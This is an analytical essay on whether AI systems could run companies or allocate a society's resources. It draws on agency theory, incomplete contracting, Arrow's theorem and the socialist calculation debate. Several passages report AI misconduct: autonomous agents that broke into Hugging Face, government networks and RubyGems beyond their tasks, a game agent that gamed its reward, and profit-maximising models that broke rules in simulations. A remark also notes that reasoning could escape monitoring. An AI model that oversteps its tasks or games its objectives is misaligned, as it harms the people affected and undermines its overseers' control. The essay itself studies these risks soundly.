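# Could AI Run Companies and Divide Resources Better Than Human Leaders?

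## What is proposed, and what "better" would mean

Companies have long used software to forecast demand, set prices and plan deliveries. In recent years, the heads of several firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have predicted that AI will do the work of a chief executive. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, has also outlined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to the whole population. They mostly have in mind AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, for example to order stock or send email.

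### An AI chief executive

The best-known statement of this idea comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on 17 October 2025 for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, which published the transcript as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Altman said "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When Cowen suggested that he must mean parts of the company, perhaps the finance department, Altman replied that he meant all of it. He was partly describing a thought experiment in which he asks what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, and uses the answer to plan the organisation. But he also said that this "clearly will happen someday", and he expected AI to do 85 percent of the running of a sizeable OpenAI division within a small number of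 years. He was willing to stay on as the public face while the AI made the decisions.

His later remarks are mixed. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would at some point do a CEO's job better than any executive, "certainly me", as Angelo (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*. By July he was saying that the world wants to know who answers for a company's bad decisions, and that people do not want an AI chief executive. He still did not rule out that one could soon be technically possible, according to Infobae's *El dilema de la IA sin rostro* (2026). Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето* reports that late in the year, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, he called the gradual transfer of control to AI a terrible idea. One can want an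 AI to run a company and humans to run the world, but the two wishes are hard to reconcile if companies like OpenAI matter as much as Altman believes.

Sundar Pichai, who heads Google and its parent company Alphabet, told the BBC in November 2025 that a chief executive's work might be among "the easier things" for AI to take on eventually. He did not name the functions he meant (Fortune, 2025). The academic economist Anton Korinek already expected in 2023 that machines would eventually be able to do everything chief executives do (Fortune, 2023).

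Mark Zuckerberg of Meta often appears in the same list, though the case for including him is weaker. The Wall Street Journal, citing an unnamed person familiar with the project, reported in March 2026 that he was building an AI agent to help him do his job. *What Mark Zuckerberg's AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example* (Zillman, 2026) adds that Meta did not immediately respond to a request for comment. At that stage, the agent was a research assistant. It fetched answers that Zuckerberg would otherwise have had to get through several layers of staff, according to The Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Builds An AI Agent CEO To Help Him Run Meta*. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese company 01.AI, uses a similar tool to find out what he missed in the roughly 400 meetings his firm held over the previous two days.

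None of these executives explains at any length why a company would be better off. The Chinese business writer Qin Shuo does, in Huxiu's *21世纪最伟大的CEO，会是一个AI吗？* (2026). He blames much of the waste, corruption and bad judgement in organisations on leaders who lack information or ability or put themselves first, and who distort the facts to protect decisions they have already made. He argues that an AI would have no private interests and could work steadily for the shareholders. He also wants business schools and regulators to train AI directors to protect small shareholders on the boards of listed companies. Qin calls his own idea utopian and somewhat naive. He also reports a cruder argument from American internet forums, that chief executives earn roughly 300 times what an ordinary worker does, so replacing them would save money faster than replacing clerks.

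### The dissent

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, finds the idea of a company run entirely by AI "too far-fetched". He points out that even a highly automated data centre needs many people to build, install and maintain it. He expects people to hand broad tasks to AI agents and then correct them in small ways as they go, which he calls macro delegation and micro steering. Agents would report back or ask for help through a new kind of inbox, according to Benzinga's *Satya Nadella Says Don't Expect Fully AI-Run Companies Anytime Soon* (2025). Nadella sells AI too, so commercial interest alone cannot explain why he and Altman disagree. His data-centre example is weaker than it looks, because a company that needs people for physical work may still not need a human leader.

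Nick Butler and Sverre Spoelstra, who study organisations at Stockholm and Lund universities, object on different grounds. In an August 2026 essay, which The Business Times carried as *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, they compare Altman's plan with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. They say Altman would reverse the trick, with algorithms making the company's decisions while he served as its friendly human face. They concede that an AI might be the better leader if the job is to maximise efficiency and pursue growth above all else. But they think that people want more from a leader, including empathy and ethical judgement, and that a language model can only imitate these.

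The argument confuses what AI systems are with what they do. Butler and Spoelstra assert that a chatbot can no more lead than a dishwasher can fall in love, but this gives no reason to expect a chatbot to make worse decisions. An executive who feels nothing for the staff may still treat them fairly. The point about concealment is valid without the dishwasher comparison. If the public sees a human in charge who decides nothing, people will hold the wrong person responsible.

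### Who decides what in a company

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own it and the people who run it. In a large company, shareholders manage very little. They elect directors, vote on a few major matters such as a merger, and can sell their shares. The directors form the board, which appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive and the managers below handle nearly everything else, including budgets, hiring, prices and suppliers. Corporate governance is the rules and bodies by which shareholders and boards direct a company and hold its managers to account. Details differ by country. In Germany's largest companies, for example, employees fill half the seats on the supervisory board.

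A board can dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. Before he returned, Emmett Shear became the company's third chief executive in three days. Shear thought that much of a chief executive's job needs no uniquely human skill.

Economists describe these relations in terms of principals and agents. An agent makes decisions on behalf of a principal, as the board does for shareholders and the chief executive does for the company. The usual difficulty is that agents know more than their principals and have interests of their own. An AI chief executive would not remove that difficulty and might add another agent, the firm that trained the system, which would have its own products to sell and perhaps other clients in the same industry.

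The law addresses this problem through fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else, which directors and senior officers owe to the company. The duty of loyalty bars them from profiting at the company's expense or deciding matters in which they have a hidden stake, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they act. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, judges rarely second-guess a business decision that turned out badly if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had nothing personal to gain. The duty therefore concerns how directors decide, and for whom, much more than whether they turn out to be right. British law requires directors to promote the success of the company for its shareholders as a whole, while having regard to employees, suppliers and the community. It does not fix how much weight each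 should get, so directors have to judge that for themselves, as would an AI in their place.

### Dividing money in a firm and in a society

A distributional decision is a choice about who receives how much. Inside a firm, such choices cover wages, bonuses, dividends, layoffs and which plant gets new machines. The executive who makes them works with the company's own money and within contracts. Workers who dislike the result can move to another employer, and investors can sell their shares. With taxes, pensions and benefits, the state takes the money by law from people who mostly cannot opt out, legislatures set the rules, and there is no annual profit figure by which to judge the division. Because of these differences, an AI's success at setting bonuses would be little evidence that it could set taxes well.

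Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains a modest proposal and a radical one, both about society at large. The modest one is an AI that helps citizens claim every benefit and service they are legally entitled to, while legislatures still decide how much that is. The radical one, near the end of the essay, is for a time when AI has become so cheap and capable that most people can no longer earn a living by working. One possibility, he writes, is a capitalist economy of AI systems that give resources to humans according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", with human values as the ultimate source of that judgement. The AI systems would then choose the rule for dividing resources as well as apply it.

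He lists this as one possible solution, alongside a large universal basic income and the chance that human labour keeps its value, but does not recommend it. He says all these solutions have "tons of possible problems" and would need much experimentation. His January 2026 follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, has a more anxious tone. He writes there that it is deeply unclear whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

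The line between firm and society could also blur if a few AI companies came to earn a large part of all income, because their decisions about their own surplus would in effect be decisions about everyone's. Altman presented an extreme version to OpenAI's staff in October 2026, as one of three scenarios. In it, a single developer builds a self-improving system first and becomes so dominant that it can cut its rivals off from computer chips. He called that outcome terrible, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026).

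### How much the AI decides

"Running a company" can mean very different amounts of authority. Take a manufacturer with a plant that employs 400 people and has lost money for three years. The company must decide whether to close it, and it could give an AI any of three degrees of delegation:

- The AI advises. It gathers the plant's costs and orders, estimates what closure would save and what severance would cost, and recommends closing. The chief executive and the board set this beside other advice and make the decision themselves.
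- The AI decides, subject to human approval. It draws up the whole plan, with a date, severance terms and a schedule for moving orders to other plants. Nothing happens until a human signs, but the human's options have shrunk to yes, no and "try again".
- The AI decides alone. It sends the staff their notices, ends the supply contracts and puts the site up for sale. Humans chose its objective beforehand, meaning the quantity or instruction that it pursues, and they can replace the system afterwards. They may hear about the closure when the workers do.

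An AI can control a decision without having formal authority over it. An adviser that selects which figures the board sees can settle the matter before the board meets, and a manager who signs forty plans a day and never refuses one has in effect let the AI decide. Zuckerberg's agent is an adviser, as far as anyone outside Meta knows. Nadella's steering comes closest to approval, while Altman in 2025 described an AI that decides alone behind a human spokesman. Qin expects a company's AI to begin as an assistant, then become a stand-in that attends meetings and answers questions with the chief executive's authority, and eventually make the decisions while the human remains as a ceremonial figure.

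A company could also mix the degrees. It might let the system reorder screws alone and only advise on plants.

### Three tests of "better"

Competence is skill at reaching a given goal. If the board wants the highest profit over five years, the AI is more competent than the present management when its choices about plants earn more than management's would have. The natural baseline for this comparison is the company's actual executives, faults included, alone or with an AI adviser. A single plant closure proves little, since nobody can observe what the plant would have earned had it stayed open.

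A competent system can still fail on fidelity, which means pursuing the goal its principals intended and staying within the law. American federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice before closing a plant. A plan that skipped the notice, or saved money by neglecting safety checks in the final months, might well raise the profit figure the system was told to maximise, but the board would not have wanted either. Qin's case for AI is mainly about fidelity, because a machine takes no bribes and has no relatives to favour. That is a real advantage over some human executives, but a system without these familiar motives for disloyalty could still pursue something other than what its owners meant.

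A decision-maker is legitimate if its right to decide is justified or accepted, whatever the quality of its decisions. The 400 workers might agree that the plant had to close and still object that no one they could question or sue had made the decision. In July 2023, Fortune quoted Wilkins, a scholar of leadership and ethics, who doubted that better decisions by AI would be enough, because people also want to feel that another human being has heard and judged them. In 2025, Altman spoke of a trust in other people that persists "even if that's irrational", which treats legitimacy as a habit that may fade with time. His July 2026 remark about who answers for bad decisions is a better argument, because it is reasonable to want someone to hold responsible, and making a model more capable does not provide such a person.

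Running a company wisely takes more than competence. A wise executive would ask whether five-year profit is the right measure for this plant, notice that the town has no other large employer, know which forecasts not to trust and recognise when a decision belongs to someone else. Competence cannot replace this judgment, because the better a system is at pursuing a badly chosen goal, the more damage it does. Butler and Spoelstra's concession about efficiency and growth amounts to the same point, that even if an AI were more competent than human executives, it would still be an open question whether anyone should want the result.

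### AI agents in late 2026

By late 2026 AI agents could carry out long and difficult technical work without supervision. Some of the clearest evidence came from break-ins that year, when autonomous agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, into Australian government networks and into RubyGems, a public store of program code. Infobae reports that they did so without explicit instructions. The break-ins were technically impressive, but the agents did not keep to their tasks, which counts against the hope that a system without greed will do so.

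In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company, whose model was involved in the Hugging Face case, had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. He also said that researchers currently check models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, but that more advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down, a problem that more engineering time may not solve.

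Few companies were close to handing the top job to an AI. Butler and Spoelstra think the companies that had named an AI as chief executive, such as the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft, probably wanted publicity. Zillman cites a survey of more than 6,000 senior leaders in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which nearly 70 percent used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28 percent did not use it at all.

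## Why the choice of goal limits what AI can settle

Qin Shuo's main argument for an AI chief executive is that a machine has no private interests. This addresses an old complaint about companies. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that directors manage "other people's money" and so rarely watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Economists call this the agency problem. If it were the only problem with human managers, an unselfish machine would nearly solve it.

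### The agency problem

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling gave the problem its standard form. When an agent such as a manager acts in her own interest, principals such as the shareholders bear much of the cost. For example, a manager might want a company jet that costs $1 million more than it brings in. If she owns the whole company, she bears the full loss. But if she owns only a tenth of the shares, the other shareholders bear $900,000 of it, so the jet is much more tempting.

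Jensen and Meckling divide agency costs into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, through audits, budget limits and pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour or to promise compensation for bad behaviour. The residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. Shareholders have no reason to push this loss to zero, since at some point another dollar of auditing saves less than a dollar. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Jensen's central idea was that organisations have to manage conflicts between principals and agents to keep their cost low.

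An AI manager looks attractive by this measure because it draws no salary, has no career to protect and gains nothing from a grand headquarters. The legal scholar Assaf Hamdani and his colleagues have suggested that algorithms may eventually make better governance decisions than individuals, partly because algorithms lack "side interests".

Even if that is right, replacing the chief executive would remove only part of the agency costs. Jensen and Meckling point out that these costs arise at every level of a firm and in any cooperative effort. An AI chief executive would still depend on divisional heads who know more about their divisions than it does and want larger budgets.

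### The tech nirvana fallacy

In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, law professors Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) object that this argument commits the fallacy of comparing a perfect machine, which nobody has, with the flawed people companies employ. People with their own interests select the machine, design it and decide which data it receives. The conflict of interest therefore moves from the manager who would have made the decision to whoever controls the software.

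Enriques and Zetzsche's main example is executive pay. A firm called Equilar sells software that scores whether executives earn too much or too little compared with their peers at similar companies. But the right pay for an executive depends on the company's plans and prospects, and managers hold most of that information. The head of information technology usually reports to the chief executive or the finance chief, and the software supplier knows who makes the purchase. Enriques and Zetzsche expect the resulting software to process the information perfectly, in whatever way best suits the people in control of it. A flattering choice of peer companies would be enough to do this, even if every number in the program were correct.

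Directors might also find this kind of influence harder to notice. A good board already suspects that the chief executive has selected the figures it sees, and it asks questions accordingly. It may be less suspicious of figures selected by an apparently objective machine.

Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that suppliers could compete to sell honest software. A few firms tend to dominate software markets, and the most useful systems would need so much adaptation to each company that management would have to help build them. Outsiders also lack accepted standards for checking code like those auditors use to check accounts. Above all, suppliers have to please the buyer, and if the buyer already wanted exactly what the shareholders want, there would be no conflict for the software to resolve.

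In 2020, the article argued that yes-or-no algorithms cannot handle cases that call for discretion, and it cited an assistant that booked barber appointments as an example of machine social skills. Language models have made both points look dated. The argument about conflicts of interest still holds because it does not depend on any technical limit, and a more capable system would be better at serving whoever configures it.

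The paper does allow for a distant future in which technology controls managers better than humans can. A blog post by its authors, *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), adds that the core problems of corporate governance may go away only when humans hand corporate control to machines, and that humans will then have "more pressing issues to worry about". If AI replaces the managers, as Altman proposes, the board and the developer will configure it instead, and the conflict might well shrink as it moves to them. A board can test a system on thousands of hypothetical decisions before giving it any authority, which no candidate for chief executive would accept. But if hundreds of companies use the same system, a hidden bias will affect all of them.

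Someone has to state the AI's goal even if the board wants what the shareholders want, the developer has no hidden stake, and the AI fully pursues the goal it receives.

### When only part of the job is measurable

Economic theory long recommended that employers pay for results, yet many pay fixed wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this by noting that most jobs contain several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also directs their attention to the tasks that earn it. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores argue that teachers will neglect curiosity and creative thinking and teach what is on the test. Factory workers paid by the piece may make shoddy pieces or ruin the machines.

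The mathematics is fairly simple when there are two tasks and only one of them is measurable. Let B₁ be the value to the principal of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task. Let d be the amount of unmeasured effort that the agent drops for every extra unit of measured effort. The best bonus for the measured task then has the same sign as

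B₁ − d × B₂.

If a teacher gives up an hour of discussion for every extra hour of drilling, d is 1. In that case, if the discussion is worth more than the drilling, the best bonus for test scores is negative, even though drilling has some value. A school could hardly pay for low scores, since any teacher can produce them without effort, so in practice the best bonus is zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to home repairs. Delays infuriate homeowners and are easy to measure, but few contracts reward the builder for finishing on time. In their model, courtesy and attention to detail cannot be measured, and the job is worthless without them. The best contract then pays a flat fee, even if the builder does not mind risk, because a reward for finishing early would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. With a flat fee, the builder is willing to divide the working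 day as the owner asks.

The pattern of pay in fast food fits this theory. Franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their restaurant's sales revenue after royalties, while managers of very similar restaurants owned by the chain typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees lose money if they run down the business, so the chain can safely let them chase sales. A salaried manager with the same incentive might neglect the restaurant's long-term value. This does not prove the theory, since other differences between the two arrangements could contribute to the difference in pay.

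An AI doesn't need a bonus and may never run short of attention. But its budget would still be limited, so whatever it spent on the measured task would be unavailable for other tasks.

### A perfect manager with the wrong goal

Suppose a company has ten units of budget to divide between sales and reputation, but measures only sales. If it spends m units on sales and r on reputation, the true value to the owners is 10√m + 10√r, so each extra unit spent on either adds less than the one before. The company tells its AI to maximise sales and does not mention reputation.

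| How the budget is split | m | r | Value from sales | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| By a weak maximiser of sales that stops at m = 7 | 7 | 3 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| By a perfect maximiser of sales | 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

The owners lose about 2 percent of the value available with the weak maximiser and 29 percent with the perfect one. A board that looked only at sales would draw the opposite conclusion, because the value from sales rises by 41 percent from the top row to the bottom.

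An ordinary selfish manager who diverted two of the ten units to her own comforts and split the other eight evenly would leave the company with 40. She would have to waste five units, half the budget, to do as much damage as the perfectly loyal machine, and most boards would dismiss her long before that.

The result depends on how much value the instruction leaves out. If spending on reputation were worth only a tenth as much, the perfect maximiser would beat both of the other splits. A rough correction also helps a great deal. An AI that gave reputation half its proper weight would choose m = 8 and r = 2, for a true value of 42.4. This assumes the company has a measure of reputation that the AI cannot raise by buying fake reviews.

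As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A company could, for example, let an AI reorder screws while people look after customers. This works less well when both tasks draw on the same money. Somebody must first decide how to split it, and in this example the split of five units for sales and five for reputation is the only decision that matters.

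### Why not write a better goal?

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield think that nobody can write a complete objective for an AI. Their 2018 paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compares an AI's objective with a contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts cannot state in advance what the parties should do in every case. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks clear until a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

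People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot think of everything, because drafting costs money and because courts cannot verify some facts. The designers of an AI face similar limits. They overlook situations, run out of time, or do not know how to turn what they want into a signal that a machine can learn from. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score by circling the same targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

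They also consider the objection that an AI, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own and takes its goal from its designer. They answer that a conflict requires only two different goals. Once the stated goal differs from the intended one, the system and its owners are pursuing different goals, and a gain for one can be a loss for the other.

Human workers fill many of the gaps in their contracts themselves. Suppose a company pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks round it because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to let AI systems draw on the norms outside the contract, such as law and custom, that guide the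 worker. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right answer changes with the case. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the vase may not matter, unless it is sacred to those patients.

The paper predates today's AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and have learned from vast amounts of human writing. Most of them would infer that they should avoid the vase. That is progress, but an agent that can infer a norm may still not follow it, and language models told to maximise profit have broken rules in simulated companies.

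Owners can also leave gaps on purpose and fill them as they learn more. Enriques and Zetzsche describe this as a large part of a board's work, since directors keep adding to a contract that nobody could have finished at the start. A board could revise an AI's goal every quarter in the same way, but then the AI would run the company while the board still did the hardest part of governing it, which is setting the goal.

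Jensen and Meckling describe a firm as a legal fiction through which owners, workers, lenders and customers with conflicting aims reach terms with one another. They therefore think it seriously misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be, as if it were a person. These people can bargain for decades without agreeing on what the company is for, but somebody has to decide that before an AI can have a goal to maximise.

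### Three ways to divide the money

The difficulty is clearest in decisions about who gets what. Suppose an AI has to choose among three ways of dividing money between Ana, Ben and Carl, and some of them leave less money in total to share.

| Division | Ana | Ben | Carl | Sum | Product | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 15 | **100** | 22,500 | 15 |
| B | 40 | 28 | 22 | 90 | **24,640** | 22 |
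| C | 28 | 27 | 26 | 81 | 19,656 | **26** |

Each of the last three columns uses a different social welfare function, a rule that ranks distributions by combining the outcomes of everyone affected. A has the largest sum, so utilitarians would choose it if a dollar did everyone the same amount of good. B has the largest product, and ranking by product counts a 10 percent gain equally whoever receives it. The worst-off person does best under C, and choosing on that basis is close to the test that the philosopher John Rawls proposed for a society's basic institutions.

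Filling in the table takes only simple arithmetic, but no amount of intelligence will show which column to use. Even "add everything up" can mean different rules, because someone has to decide how much each person's dollars count, and that decision determines the division. If each dollar for Carl counts three times because he is the poorest, the totals for A, B and C become 130, 134 and 133, and B wins. If it counts four times, they become 145, 156 and 159, and C wins.

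Efficiency cannot settle the matter either. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off, and every move between A, B and C hurts somebody. Markets don't provide a neutral answer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that perfectly competitive and complete markets would lead to an efficient result, but one that gives little weight to people who start with little. In theory, such markets could also produce any other final distribution if society first changed what people start with, but society would then have to choose those starting points.

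An AI could still contribute a lot. It might show that C would not shrink the total to 81, or find a fourth division that gives the three people 61, 29 and 27. All three would prefer this fourth division to anything in the table, so they would no longer need to argue about A, B and C.

### Could an AI learn the goal from people?

People don't have to write the AI's goal down by hand. Some methods infer it from what people do, while others ask people to judge a sample of the system's actions and predict how they would judge the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a system that is uncertain about its goal may also value human input. These methods would work well for the ten-unit budget. Owners who saw the likely results of several splits could say which they preferred, and the AI could infer that reputation matters even if nobody mentioned it. It would learn less if the damage to reputation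 took years to appear.

An AI that learns what Ana, Ben and Carl want will learn three different goals. If each cares only about his or her own share, Ana ranks the divisions A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Carl ranks them C, B, A. Even if the AI knows these rankings perfectly, it still needs a rule for combining them. Majority voting happens to work here, since B beats both A and C by two votes to one. Researchers have trained an AI on majority votes about how to divide money.

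But majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose the options, again in the order Ana, Ben, Carl, are X = (50, 30, 10), Y = (10, 50, 30) and Z = (30, 10, 50). Ana and Ben prefer X to Z, Ana and Carl prefer Z to Y, and Ben and Carl prefer Y to X. Whichever option the AI chooses, two of the three people would prefer one of the others.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no cleverer rule can avoid every difficulty of this kind. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. It adds two modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet all these conditions. More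 data and faster computers do not change this result. Asking people to rank the options by what they think fair, instead of what they want for themselves, helps only if it brings their rankings closer together.

The theorem does not apply when opinions follow a suitable pattern. For example, if the options are tax rates from low to high, and each person likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces a consistent ranking. An AI could help find out whether opinions fit that pattern. A society can also give up one of the theorem's conditions. It could, for instance, award points for first, second and third place, and accept that a new option may then reverse the order of two old ones.

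The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more information than rankings, such as the sum and the worst-off test, which compare one person's outcome with another's. An AI can learn from Carl's behaviour how much he would give up to get medicine instead of a holiday, but not how much his medicine should count against Ana's holiday. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that any coherent social welfare function requires a collective judgement about values, and that some people will inevitably disagree with the result. This goes a little beyond what Arrow proved, but it seems right.

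None of this favours human leaders over machines. A board or parliament that chooses B is also choosing one defensible rule over others rather than finding a neutral optimum, and its authority to choose comes from shareholders or voters, who can take it away. An AI could apply a rule chosen in the same way, perhaps more consistently than officials do, and Arrow's theorem would be no objection to that.

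## Whether one system could allocate an economy's resources

Even if a society agrees on its goal, in the form of a social welfare function, it still has to divide its resources, such as steel between railways and hospitals. In a market economy, no single person or body makes this decision for everyone. Each firm makes its own plans based on the prices of what it buys and sells. Economists have argued for a century about whether a single planner could do as well. Many of the objections to central planning concern the limits of human minds, so AI is a reason to reconsider them.

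### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), a reply to Otto Neurath, who thought central planning was feasible. Mises focused mainly on capital goods, such as machines and factories. A planner considering a new railway can list the steel and labour it needs and the journeys it would shorten, but cannot add tonnes to hours. Prices express all of these in one unit, and they arise because owners bid against each other. If the state owns every machine, nobody trades machines, so they have no real prices, and the planner cannot tell whether the railway is worth its cost.

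The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planner needs prices but not a market in capital goods. A planning board would set a price for each capital good. The managers of state factories would take these prices as given and expand production until one more unit costs as much as it sells for. The board would raise the price of steel, for example, when there was a shortage and lower it when there was a surplus. Lange thought markets find their prices by much the same trial and error.

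Lange had asked how a planner who has the facts about resources, techniques and wants could find the best allocation. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek objected that no one person ever has all these facts. One person knows about a ship that is sailing half empty, and another knows about spare stock in a warehouse. Such facts change daily, and people cannot put some of what they know into words. The knowledge problem is the difficulty of gathering in one place the scattered knowledge that good allocation needs. Hayek thought prices make much of this gathering unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users around the world use less of it without having to learn why.

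Lange returned to the subject in an essay on computers and the market, published in 1967 after his death. He wrote that his old task had become much simpler, since an electronic computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. He accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer. The essay is a good answer to the 1930s complaint that nobody could solve so many equations in time. It does little to answer Hayek's 1945 objection, because a computer cannot use facts that nobody has given it.

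A planner therefore has to compute the answer, collect knowledge that people have never written down, and get people to report truthfully what they know. Economists studied truthful reporting closely only after Hayek's essay, and it may be the hardest of the three problems for AI to solve.

### Two departments and one machine

A company has one new machine, which would earn $80,000 in Assembly or $50,000 in Packing. Each department knows only its own figure. When a planner asks how much the machine would earn, there is no penalty for exaggerating, so both departments say $100,000, the highest figure anyone would believe. The planner can do no better than toss a coin, which yields $65,000 on average instead of $80,000. More computing power would not help, because the two reports are identical and don't show where the machine would earn more.

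The company could hold a second-price auction instead. Each department submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the machine but uses its own budget to pay the amount the other department bid.

| Bids | Winner | Price | Assembly's gain | Packing's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful: Assembly 80, Packing 50 | Assembly | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Assembly exaggerates: 100 against 50 | Assembly | 50 | 30 | 0 |
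| Assembly bids too low: 40 against 50 | Packing | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Packing exaggerates: 80 against 90 | Packing | 80 | 0 | −30 |

Neither department can gain by lying about what the machine is worth to it. A department's bid affects only whether it wins, because the other department's bid sets the price. If it bids its true value, it wins whenever the price is below that value and loses whenever the price is above it. This holds whatever the other department bids, so neither has to guess the other's bid.

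An auction is a mechanism, a set of rules that turns people's reports or actions into an allocation. An AI could run this one, but so could a clerk with two envelopes, because the rules themselves give bidders a reason to be honest. AI would be more useful if the company were allocating hundreds of machines, operators and rooms at once, some of them worthless without others. Charging each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders would still make honest bidding the best strategy, but finding the best combination of bids can take an enormous amount of computation.

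If headquarters refills any budget that runs out, the auction price will no longer deter departments from exaggerating. Like any other market, an auction also favours bidders who start with more money, though headquarters can correct for this by giving Packing a larger budget.

An AI might not need to ask the departments, because it could estimate the 80 and the 50 itself from order books and machine logs. This is probably the best hope for an AI planner, since people cannot easily lie about what it can observe. But once the departments knew how it worked, they would have a reason to pad their order books. The company could also let one AI run both departments for the good of the whole firm, which might remove the motive to lie. In an economy with millions of owners, however, AI agents would still be bidding for people with different interests, and they might exaggerate more skilfully than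 people do.

### The case against AI planning

Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that data and AI would make a planned economy possible within about three decades. The economist Fernández-Villaverde (2020) rejects this prediction in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, though he uses machine learning in his own research. His main example is his department's teaching timetable at the University of Pennsylvania. About 32 lecturers say what they would like to teach, and finding the best allocation takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet.

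However, the lecturers have no reason to be honest. A lecturer who would not much mind teaching a large new course gains nothing by admitting it, so he asks for a small class on an old topic. If the department asked lecturers to name a price for teaching each course, much as in Lange's scheme, a lecturer who believed his colleagues disliked a course would name a higher price for it. He might even disguise his tastes from the day he is hired, so that his colleagues misjudge him years later.

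Fernández-Villaverde concedes that some mechanism might get the lecturers to tell the truth in this case, but he expects it to be too complex for larger problems. He concludes that machine learning will never solve even the timetable problem, however much data it has. This seems too strong, because a capable AI could help with the complexity, both for the department and for lecturers who had AI agents to bid for them. He is right that data alone will not make the lecturers honest. Even a timetable based on honest answers would not make them teach well, since their effort is hard to measure.

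One of his two other objections is that there is too little data. As a rule of thumb, he says, a complex neural network needs about ten million labelled examples, while the United States had only 292 quarters of reliable figures for national output from 1947 to 2019. Language models have weakened this objection because they can apply what they learned elsewhere to a problem with few examples, though they cannot lengthen the record of national output.

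The other objection is the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so old patterns may not hold under a new policy. Fernández-Villaverde used to fly between Philadelphia and Boston, and an airline could learn from past sales how much he would pay for business class. But when the airline tightened its rules on free upgrades, his own chance of getting one rose, so he was less willing to pay, and the airline could not tell from the old data how much less.

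Companies can often test decisions by experimenting. If a café moves its soda next to the till, it can measure the extra sales, and the national price of soda hardly changes. A government that told every shop in the country to do the same would change prices and diets everywhere, and it would have no otherwise identical country to compare the results with. An AI could therefore learn to run a café chain very well without learning much about how to run an economy. Researchers have let AI set taxes in simulated economies, but simulated taxpayers may not respond as real ones would.

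### The case for central control

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI undermines much of Hayek's case. Computers have long been able to store written facts. AI can also learn skills that people cannot describe, for example from recordings of experienced workers, and find patterns that no human would notice. A local shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now find out from its sales data. AI can also take in far more information at once than a human manager.

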